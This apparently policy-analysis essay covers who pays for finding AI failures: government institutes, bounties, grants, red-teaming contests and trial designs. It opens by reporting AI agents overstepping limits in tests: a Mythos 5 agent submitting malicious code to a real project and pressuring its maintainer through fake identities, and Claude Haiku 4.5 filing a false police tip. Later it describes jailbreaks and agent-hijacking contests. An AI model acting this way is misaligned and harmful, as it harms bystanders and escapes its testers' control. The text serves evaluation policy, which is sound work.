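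The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. It had given them internet access and turned off some of the developers' safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* found that AI agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations, across ten of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted harmful code to a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

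An outsider, Sinan Can Demir, helped by warning the maintainer that the code was malicious, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had planned to spend that week improving a résumé. According to OODA Loop's *How a Texas student blew the whistle*, two other accounts insisted that the code was harmless, but Demir did not back down, and assumed the opponent was a human hacker until AISI made contact.

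AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They had relied on general security monitoring, and nobody was watching the agents as they worked. AISI published its first account on August 4.

British taxpayers paid for the investigation. GitHub, which hosts the project, helped clean up and suspended the fake accounts, according to Carrier Management (2026). The maintainer and Demir contributed their time. In the summary of its response, AISI describes notifying the people affected but mentions no payment to them. AISI found no real-world harm but said the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

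In October, AISI researchers reported on simulations that recreated the situation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model, in its reasoning, often treated its targets as part of the simulation, for reasons that didn't hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Testers therefore can't rely on a model's judgment to protect bystanders. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. AISI's cyber tests no longer include internet access as standard, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

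The Philadelphia police learned of their case much later. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip through the department's website on unsolved murders, posing as someone who might have seen a person matching a description. Anthropic was having the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out sending forms.

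The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Its officials then spent time meeting Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

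Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases, some involving other government websites, had minimal real-world impact. That description of the outcome seems fair, but the outcome depended partly on a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control. The company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

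Testers can usually avoid exposing bystanders to a test, even if discovering some failures through use is unavoidable, because they decide whether to connect an agent to the internet and how closely to watch it. Building realistic copies of websites costs money, and some tests will be less realistic when run on copies. The organization that runs the test should accept both the expense and the lost realism as part of searching for failures. If real people still have to deal with the consequences, it should also pay for their time. Forty hours of work by a maintainer and a student at $50 an hour would come to $2,000, a small amount for a state institute or a large developer.

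Fast notice is worth more to victims than a small payment, since they may need to undo something or warn others. If the deadline for notice started only when the tester discovered the problem, testers could easily meet it by not looking. The police would still have waited more than two months under such a rule. Testers should therefore also have to review the records soon after any run in which an agent could reach real systems.

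Anthropic's experience shows that such a review is feasible but can miss incidents. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had entered other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had overlooked some records, and that in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. This search found no further case as serious. The organization affected in January went about seven months without a warning, which it could have received within days if Anthropic had reviewed the test when it ended.

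## What should governments search for themselves?

Finding the hypothetical jailbreak is worth $120,000 to everyone combined after triage, but no developer acting alone would pay more than $5,000 to find it. A government can fund the search through taxes, so nobody can avoid contributing by waiting for others to pay. It can then share the finding with all four developers.

Some tests also need knowledge that private testers lack. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a biological weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) describes testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. Few outside researchers could judge such an answer, and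 fewer could store it safely. AISI's staff can judge it because the institute recruits partly from the intelligence agencies.

Other harms fall on people whom no customer or insurer represents. In 2025 AISI published a study that found chatbots can change people's political opinions. A developer has little to gain from paying for that research, and voters are unlikely to pool money to fund it.

### What taxpayers might be paying for

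Developers receive $20,000 of the finding's $120,000 value, so if everyone paid in proportion to their benefit, taxpayers would pay for five-sixths of the search. But the developers created the flaw. If a factory polluted a river, few people would want residents downstream to pay five-sixths of the cost of finding the leak.

Public searching can also replace private searching. A developer acting alone would spend $900 looking for the jailbreak. If the government spent $900 first and shared the result, the developer would have no reason to search, and the chance of finding the jailbreak would stay at 20%. If the government spent $13,600, the amount that would be best for everyone, total spending would rise by only $12,700 because the government's money would replace the developer's $900.

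That loss is small because the developer was searching so little. If liability had already led the developer to spend $8,100, the same public search would add only $5,500. Taxpayers therefore get the most for their money where developers have the least reason to search, such as when victims can't trace the harm or the damage would exceed everything the developer owns.

### Who tests for the state in 2026

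AISI is part of Britain's science ministry and has about 100 technical staff. The New York Times reports that the government has backed it with £360 million. Except for senior leaders, its staff can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies.

AISI has no regulatory power. Developers choose whether to let it test their models, and they don't tell it how they trained them. This access can still be valuable. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

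Much of AISI's other research goes only to certain government agencies and companies. In 2025, for example, AISI tested how far open-weight models lagged behind the best closed ones at hacking, but kept the evaluations internal. It later mentioned the result, a lag of 6 to 10 months, when it published a newer comparison. Businesses deciding how quickly to improve their defenses could have used the earlier figure.

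The American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST received $55 million for AI work in the last budget, including $10 million for the center, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the center's funding at about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget.

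A bill in Congress would double the center's funding to $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

CAISI also depends on voluntary agreements. Under those announced in May 2026, developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards, and officials from other agencies can take part in the tests, including in classified settings (NIST, 2026).

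The European Union's AI Office has stronger legal rights. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them, including their source code, when it needs to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. It may also appoint outside experts to run the evaluations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But access is useful only if the office knows what to test, and in the international joint tests of AI models it ran tests that others had designed, according to Adan and colleagues.

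### When politics sets the priorities

CAISI shows how quickly a government can change what a public tester does. In spring 2026, its new director, former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, was reportedly pushed out after four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The next director resigned within months. By November, the center still had no permanent leader.

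In June, officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order directed three other agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. It also let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the center keep publishing where possible (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

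One of those three agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had lost a third of its staff under the same administration, according to the Brennan Center. In August, the government finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not published the framework by September 10 (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, the government was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

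Some people quoted by ABC News fear that officials will alter or mute findings to please the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money. The center's official duties give some support to the first group's fear. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center must assess the security of American and foreign systems, but also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The second duty gives it a reason to be quieter about flaws in American models. The same page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the reported order to stop publishing, so the pause may not have applied equally to foreign models.

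A government can keep an attack method secret and still publish that it ran a test, which version of the system it tested and how serious the result was. Without that information, voters can't tell whether the testers found nothing, found something and had it fixed, or never looked.

### A hardened network and a six-hour jailbreak

AISI's most striking result of 2026 came from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path, so a model had to find its own way in.

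*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for two of OpenAI's newest models and an older one.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | | |

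The models had no human help, but AISI had turned off their cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly warns that the result doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

OpenAI already knew most of this. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, it said it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level in its safety policy that covers models able to attack well-defended systems without human help. It gave Astra that rating at launch, about two weeks before AISI published. It had also strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI reported that in tests with jailbreaks aimed at getting help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

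AISI's public test still added to what private testing had shown. The private evaluator Irregular had found that GPT-6 Astra could threaten real systems, but its tests produced no successful attacks on fully hardened targets (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). AISI and Irregular used different targets, so their results don't contradict each other. But a bank that had read only Irregular's assessment might have trusted a hardened network too much. After AISI published its results, the National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their defenses immediately.

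Zero Energy measured a dangerous ability, which counts as a flaw in the sense used here only if someone can get past the safeguards. AISI also tests safeguards. The New York Times reported that in spring 2026 AISI's team broke through those on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. The team shares such results with the developers, who try to fix the problem and report back. This finding was probably more useful to OpenAI than the Zero Energy result, because OpenAI could fix the problem. A profitable company could also have paid for this kind of work itself.

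### A test result is not an approval

People may mistake a good result in a government test for a guarantee of safety. Suppose a model had failed all 12 attempts to break into Zero Energy. A model that succeeds 22% of the time would have about a 5% chance of failing 12 times in a row, so the result would not rule out a serious danger. The test would also not have covered the model's medical advice or its treatment of children.

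ABC News compares AI testing with American crash tests, in which officials run cars into walls, publish the data and set safety standards. The car a customer buys has much the same body as the one that passed, but a developer can change a model or its safeguards the week after a test. Governments should therefore state the conditions of their tests, just as auditors should, and developers shouldn't be allowed to advertise a test as an endorsement.

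### Testing, ordering tests or checking them

A government that runs its own tests controls what they cover, and it can use the same test on many developers' models. If ten specialists, each earning the £145,000 maximum, had built the Zero Energy network in five months, their pay would have come to about £600,000. If four developers each built a similar network, they would spend about £2.4 million between them. AISI expects to test other companies' models, which would spread the cost further.

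But a government has to hire those ten people. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that recruiting them is especially hard because they could easily earn more at private companies. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do much of the checking, partly so that society doesn't rely entirely on governments' expertise and speed.

Ordering a developer to pay for a specified test moves the expense to the company that profits from the model. This approach suits dangers that officials can describe but lack the staff to investigate. The government would still need enough expertise to write a good order and recognize an inadequate response. If the developer chooses who carries out the test, this approach has the same problems as the auditee-pays model.

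The third arrangement needs the fewest public staff. Developers run their own tests and submit the results, and officials repeat a random sample. To make honesty pay, officials have to check often enough that a dishonest developer expects to lose more in penalties than it gains. If *G* is the gain from a false report, *F* the penalty and *d* the chance that a check exposes the false report, the chance of a check must be at least

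*q* = *G* / (*d* × *F*).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing a new model properly costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a flaw that would delay the release at a cost of $10 million. A developer that skips the tests and reports good results saves $1 million in testing and an average of $2 million in delay costs, or $3 million in all. The table shows how often officials would have to check.

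| Penalty | If a check exposes every false report | If it exposes half of them |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 60% of releases | Even checking every release is not enough |
| $10 million | 30% | 60% |
| $30 million | 10% | 20% |
| $100 million | 3% | 6% |

If five developers each released six models a year, and officials tested 20% of them at $1 million each, the tests would cost $6 million a year. Testing all 30 would cost $30 million, three times the American center's budget.

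A $30 million penalty is realistic in Europe, where a developer with €1 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €30 million. The institutes in Britain and the United States cannot fine anyone, and without a penalty, no number of checks is enough to deter false reports. A developer caught submitting one might lose customers' trust, but it could also stop cooperating with the institute.

Officials must randomly choose which releases to check after developers submit their results, because a developer that knows a release won't be checked can safely invent its results. The developer must also keep an exact copy of the version it tested. Officials should also allow for results that differ by chance. If they wrongly accuse an honest developer in 2% of checks, then with a 20% chance of a check and a $30 million penalty, the expected fine for each honest release is $120,000. Officials could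 reduce this by repeating a suspicious test before imposing a penalty.

Officials could also add their own questions to each check, to look for dangers the developer never tested for. In July 2026 NIST introduced a platform that grades models with data their developers don't have (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Developers can't prepare a model for questions they haven't seen, and officials can use the same questions for every model as long as they keep them secret.

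### Grants and prizes

Governments can also pay outsiders to search. A grant covers the work even if it finds nothing, while a prize, like a bounty, pays only for success. In the earlier example, a bounty hunter whose $2,000 search had a 25% chance of success and a 20% risk of coming second needed a $10,000 prize to break even. If the government instead gave $2,000 grants to 50 people and assigned each a different area so that no two searches overlapped, it would spend $100,000 and expect 12 or 13 findings, at an average of $8,000 each.

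The grants are cheaper only if people search just as hard without a prize. If their chance of success fell to 15%, each finding would cost about $13,300. A government could reduce the risk of people searching less hard by renewing grants only for those who document a careful search, even if they found nothing. Grants also suit people who can't work unpaid for a month, and research on subjects such as bias, where it is hard to say in advance what would deserve a prize.

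Prizes work better when officials can define success. In 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, awarded $4 million to the winner of a contest to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws. DARPA had planted flaws in the programs, so it could count how many each system found. A Senate bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026, would create a temporary federal prize program for AI research and shared places to test AI systems, according to congress.wiki (2026). The prizes would help find failures in deployed systems only if officials made that one of the goals.

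### Countries that rely on others' tests

Governments can also free ride on each other's work. If Britain finds a jailbreak and the developer fixes its model everywhere, people in Kenya and Canada are safer at British taxpayers' expense. Most countries couldn't easily do the same work. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power. They also cite research showing that AI systems cost more per useful answer in languages with little training data. Providers charge in dollars, so a fall in the local currency can raise the price of a test halfway through.

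A country that relies on other countries to test AI systems gets tests for the risks that worry those countries. A British team, for example, may never check whether a model helps scammers imitate a Kenyan mobile payment service. A country in this position also can't count on seeing the results, because AISI shares much of its research selectively and the American center has largely stopped publishing.

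Kenya has gained some influence over the joint tests, moving from labeling data to designing tasks. But an institute that doesn't run the models itself may not be able to repeat a test after the next update. Adan and colleagues want access to come with control over priorities, methods and publication, and with the means to continue the work.

Wealthier institutes could make this easier at little cost. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used $168 of computing, while building the network took five months. If AISI gave them remote access to its networks, partner institutes could test new models without rebuilding the networks, and AISI wouldn't have to hand over files that might leak to attackers or end up in a model's training data. Kenyan researchers could add their own fraud tests to the same system and decide when to run them and whether to publish the results.

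## How can one tell which arrangement finds more?

Companies' own staff, hired evaluators, bounty hunters and government testers all find flaws in AI systems. Someone paying for the search would want to know which of them finds the most for the money. Counting their reports, the obvious method, can hide large differences.

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in the same university network. Two versions of one agent each submitted 11 findings. One version had nine valid findings and a severity-weighted score of 54, while the other had six and a score of 29.

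### From reports to safety-relevant discoveries

A better measure leaves out false reports and duplicates, gives more weight to severe flaws, and counts only those that someone has acted on. It then divides the result by what everyone spent:

score = severity points for new, confirmed flaws that someone acted on / cost to all parties.

Suppose one company runs an open bounty and a similar company hires an evaluator. The table uses Lin and colleagues' weights, which give 8 points for a critical flaw, 5 for high severity, 3 for medium and 2 for low.

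| All numbers invented | Open bounty | Hired evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 300 | 60 |
| Confirmed reports | 90 | 48 |
| Different flaws, all new to the company | 45 | 40 |
| Critical, high, medium and low severity | 0, 1, 4, 40 | 5, 10, 15, 10 |
| Severity points | 97 | 155 |
| Points for flaws the company acted on | 74 | 112 |
| Cost to all parties | $148,000 | $160,000 |
| Points per $10,000 | 5 | 7 |

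The bounty brings in five times as many reports as the evaluator. Without false reports and duplicates, the bounty is only slightly ahead, and accounting for severity puts the evaluator ahead. With different numbers, the bounty could just as easily have come out ahead.

The cost has to include unpaid work. The company with the bounty spends only $60,000, $40,000 on rewards and $20,000 on checking. But the hunters put in time and model access worth $128,000, and the rewards cover less than a third of that. Per $10,000 of the company's own money, the bounty earns 12 points and looks better than the evaluator. That figure matters to the company, but a government or pooled fund should also count the hunters' losses, because people may not keep working at a loss.

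Counting only flaws that someone acted on can be unfair to the finder, since a company may ignore a good report. It is therefore worth publishing the points both with and without the flaws that no one acted on. A large gap suggests that the company needs more people to make repairs and that paying for more searching would do little good.

Severity points also have a weakness: with these weights, four minor flaws count as much as one critical flaw, even one that could help someone make a weapon. For safety, it makes more sense to count safety-relevant discoveries separately. A safety-relevant discovery is a new, confirmed finding of a flaw that could cause serious harm, reported to someone who can act on it. If flaws of high or critical severity qualify, the bounty produced one such discovery for $148,000, while the evaluator produced 15 at about $10,700 each.

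Finding even a severe flaw may not be worth much. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, point out that a report's value also depends on whether an attacker would have exploited the flaw before someone else reported it. A flaw that could cause $1 million of harm but has a 1% chance of being exploited carries an expected loss of $10,000, while one that could cause $100,000 of harm and has a 50% chance carries an expected loss of $50,000.

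Nobody can directly observe the chance that attackers will find a flaw, so Atefi and colleagues looked at how often a second person independently reported the same one. In the released versions of two web browsers, Chromium and Firefox, this happened to about 9% of flaws. A duplicate report suggests that attackers may find the flaw too, so the company should repair it sooner, but the report doesn't count as a new discovery.

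Atefi and colleagues also identified 55 flaws that attackers had exploited, among more than 31,000 valid reports. In Firefox, 62.5% of the exploited flaws were critical, compared with 25.8% of those that outsiders reported. The number of exploited flaws is small, but the difference suggests that a bounty program can produce many valid reports without concentrating on the kinds of flaws attackers exploit.

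### Estimating what remains unfound

A program that finds 40 flaws has done well if there were 50 and badly if there were 1,000. Two independent searches of the same system can give a rough idea of the total. Suppose one search finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 12 are the same. The second search found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, its 30 findings imply a total of

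40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

Together the searches found 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain.

Biologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and count the marked fish in the next catch. The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. In this example, the 95% range is about 65 to 130, even if the searches are independent.

If both teams use the same methods, the estimate will usually be too low. Two teams that try the same published jailbreaks in English will find many of the same flaws and miss the same Polish-language ones. If the overlap rose from 12 to 24, the estimate would fall to 50. The teams would already have found 46 flaws and might conclude that only four were left.

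The estimate is also too low when some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose a system has 50 easy flaws, each with a 60% chance of being found in a search, and 200 hard ones, each with a 5% chance. A search finds 40 flaws on average, 30 of them easy. Two searches will have about 18.5 in common, almost all easy, so the estimate is 40 × 40 / 18.5, or about 86, when the system has 250.

The estimate can instead be far too high if one team tests medical advice and the other tests coding agents, because they may have almost no findings in common. False reports also inflate it, because two teams are unlikely to make the same mistakes. If 10 of the second team's 30 findings were false, the correct estimate would be 40 × 20 / 12, or about 67. Reviewers should therefore confirm the findings before comparing them.

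*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested such estimates on software requirements documents with between 15 and 29 known defects. It combined inspectors' results into teams of two to six and compared the estimates from several formulas with the true totals. The estimates were generally too low, and no formula was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the recommended formula's estimates were typically 27% too low. It did better with four or more, partly because it accounts for some defects being harder to find than others.

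An estimate can also be badly wrong without looking wrong. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used the same idea to count actions by AI agents that were missing from their activity logs. Two of the logs lost entries in the same outages. The 95% range estimated from those two logs alone contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimates were 54 actions too low on average. Adding a different kind of record, the final state of the system the agents had worked on, raised that to 269 runs. Teams that search for flaws should likewise use different methods on the same area.

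Mistakes in recognizing duplicates also distort the estimate. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) raises this problem even for crashes in ordinary programs. If reviewers counted two wordings of one jailbreak as different flaws, they would undercount the overlap and overestimate how many flaws remained undiscovered.

A single search can answer the narrower question of how likely the next test is to reveal a new kind of failure. *STADS* (2018), a paper that treats software testing like the search for new species, estimates this chance by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. Suppose 1,000 test conversations reveal 20 kinds of failure, five of which appeared only once. The chance that the next conversation reveals a new kind is about 5 in 1,000, so the tester should expect to need about 200 more. At 10 cents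 each, those conversations would cost about $20, not counting the cost of reading the answers. A funder could compare that price across programs and move money to the one with the lowest. But the formula covers only failures that this kind of test can produce.

### Browser bounties and hired staff

The best-known comparison of bounties with employees comes from web browsers. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) found that over three years Google spent about $580,000 on 501 bounties for Chrome, while Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 for Firefox. Bounties accounted for 28% of the repaired flaws listed in Google's security advisories and 24% of those in Mozilla's.

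Finifter and colleagues compared each program with a single employee on a browser security team, who would cost about $500 a day. The Chrome program cost $485 a day and the Firefox program $658. According to Network Computing's *Bug Bounty Programs Beat Internal Researchers*, Google paid 371 bounties while its most productive employee found 263 flaws. Mozilla paid 148 bounties while its most productive employee found 48 flaws.

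We can turn these figures into a price per flaw. Each company paid about $400,000 for flaws in released versions, the ones compared here, according to SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*. An employee with a $100,000 salary and 50% overhead costs $450,000 over three years.

| | Bounties | Most productive employee |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | $1,100 per flaw | $1,700 per flaw |
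| Firefox | $2,700 per flaw | $9,400 per flaw |

The bounties look cheaper than even the best employee, who may also have had other duties. But this comparison leaves out the cost of checking reports and the hunters' unpaid time. Of 82 outsiders who reported Chrome flaws, only three earned more than $80,000 from Google over the three years. The study therefore shows that bounties were good value for Google and Mozilla, but not that they took less time and money overall.

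The later study by Atefi and colleagues suggests that bounties and staff partly complement each other. They compared outsiders' reports on the two browsers with those from the companies' own teams and found significant differences in the types of flaws, their severity and the parts of the browser they affected. For example, Google's staff most often reported errors in which Chromium read or wrote outside the memory set aside for a task, while outsiders most often reported its use of memory it had already released. A company that replaced one group with the other would probably lose some kinds of findings, even if the total stayed the same.

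### People against automated searches

Lin and colleagues' ten professionals also complemented one another. They submitted 69 valid findings, covering 49 different flaws. Two of the flaws appeared in most people's submissions, but most of the others appeared in only one or two people's. Each professional received $2,000, so the pay came to about $400 per flaw. Hiring only the best of them would have saved $18,000 but found only 13 flaws.

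The better version of Lin and colleagues' agent ranked second overall, ahead of nine professionals. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional, but the agents submitted more false reports. The models dated from 2025, so current ones would probably do much better. The targets were ordinary computers, so the results might not apply to finding failures in an AI model.

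Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, examined records from 1,674 users of a website with 30 challenges that involved attacking AI models, such as getting a model to reveal protected information. Users who automated at least some of their attempts on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, people working by hand were faster when they succeeded.

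Users chose their own methods, so the difference could come from skill or persistence. Someone who writes a program to attack a challenge may also be more likely to keep trying. Mulla and colleagues also had to infer who had used automation, and they classed any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated. Because each challenge had a known goal, the study can't show which method is better at finding a failure nobody has thought of.

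Researchers can also make the comparison unfair by accident. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest in which people tried to hijack AI agents that automated methods had also attacked. A person's attack counted only if the agent also finished the user's original task, while an automated attack could count even if the agent didn't finish it. If people had succeeded less often, the stricter rule might have been the reason.

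### What public contests show

Public contests attract far more people than a company could hire. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* describes a 2023 contest that offered $37,500 in prizes for getting language models to ignore their instructions. Gray Swan, an AI security company, held a much larger contest in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Contestants tried to make AI agents break rules in 44 simulated situations, such as one where the agent was a medical clerk protecting patients' records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives the results.

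| Gray Swan contest, 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 |
| Models | 22 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million |
| Successful attempts | More than 62,000 |
| Prize money | $171,800 |

The prizes came to less than $3 per success, but the 62,000 successes represent fewer distinct flaws, because many repeated the same approach and there were only 968 combinations of a model and a situation. For a later benchmark, the organizers kept 4,700 attacks, with at most five for each combination. The prizes also covered only part of the cost. If the participants spent an average of ten hours each, at $50 an hour, their time was worth about $1 million.

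The contest was good at showing how widespread known kinds of failure were. Contestants got every model to break its rules, and attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on others, so a single search produced information about models from eight developers. But the organizers had chosen the 44 situations in advance, so contestants had no reason to report a different kind of failure. No other group searched the same agents with the same budget, so the results can't show whether hired evaluators would have found more.

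Gray Swan has since held the contest regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, with the British and American government institutes among the partners. A three-week bounty with large prizes now covers attacks on agents that companies already offer to customers. Regular rounds could show how much prizes matter. Google's 2024 reward increase allowed only a comparison of the months before and after it, but a contest organizer could randomly assign larger prizes to half the situations and see whether contestants found more serious flaws there.

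### A trial that could settle more of the question

No study has compared the main ways of funding a search for failures on the same AI systems. Such a study would give equal budgets to a developer's own staff, an evaluator the developer hires, an evaluator a pooled fund hires, and an open bounty, then count the failures each found and missed. Existing comparisons also leave out much of what searchers spend.

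Suppose a fund prepares 25 test systems and divides the search of each into four areas: jailbreaks, hijacked agents, leaks of private data and dangerous medical advice. For each system, it randomly assigns each of the four arrangements to a different area. This gives every arrangement 25 searches and prevents companies from steering the easier problems to one of them. At $20,000 each, the 100 searches would cost $2 million. The fund would ask all bounty hunters, including those who find nothing, to register and record their hours so that it could compare the full costs.

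Before the searches begin, a separate team would plant an average of four serious flaws in each area, using copies of the systems that the public can't access. It might train a model to misstate the dose of one drug, or give an agent a secret key it doesn't need. Each arrangement would have 100 planted flaws to find. If one found 60% and another 40%, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided that finding one flaw didn't affect the chance of finding another. In practice, a good team may find most of the flaws in an area and a poor one may miss them all, so the trial would probably need to be larger.

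The number of planted flaws should vary from area to area, because searchers who knew there were always four would stop after the fourth. But the numbers should be similar overall across arrangements. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how well language models find planted flaws in computer code. One model found 91% of them when each file contained one flaw, but 39% when each contained nine. An arrangement that relied on AI could therefore look worse just because its areas had more flaws.

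Planted flaws can also help estimate how many natural ones remain. If an arrangement finds 60 of its 100 planted flaws and 90 natural ones, it has probably found about 60% of the natural flaws. That implies a total of 150 natural flaws, with 60 still unfound. The estimate is reliable only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the natural ones. To check this, the fund could have a second team search a random fifth of the areas with different methods.

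Reviewers should confirm the reports and rate their severity without knowing which arrangement produced them. The fund should also announce in advance which results it will compare, such as the share of planted flaws found, the number of new natural flaws that could cause serious harm, and the cost of each. Otherwise, supporters of each arrangement could pick the result that favored it.

This trial would measure how well evaluators search, but not how they behave when honesty may lose them a client. An evaluator who knows that the fund has planted flaws has little reason to hide them to please a developer, so the trial could make the auditee-pays model look better than it is. The Gujarat experiment avoided this problem by changing how auditors were chosen and paid in real audits of working factories.

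A second trial could do the same with real AI releases. For each new model, a random draw would decide whether the developer or the fund chose the evaluator. With the developer's general consent, the fund would plant four flaws in the evaluator's copy, telling neither the developer nor the evaluator what they were. If five developers each released six models a year, 50 releases would take about 20 months and give the evaluators under each arrangement 100 planted flaws to look for.

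Real releases would also reveal failures that nobody had thought to plant. For a year after each release, the fund could collect serious flaws reported by users, outside researchers and the developer, and test whether each was present in the version the evaluator examined. If it was, the fund would record a miss for the method used to choose that evaluator.
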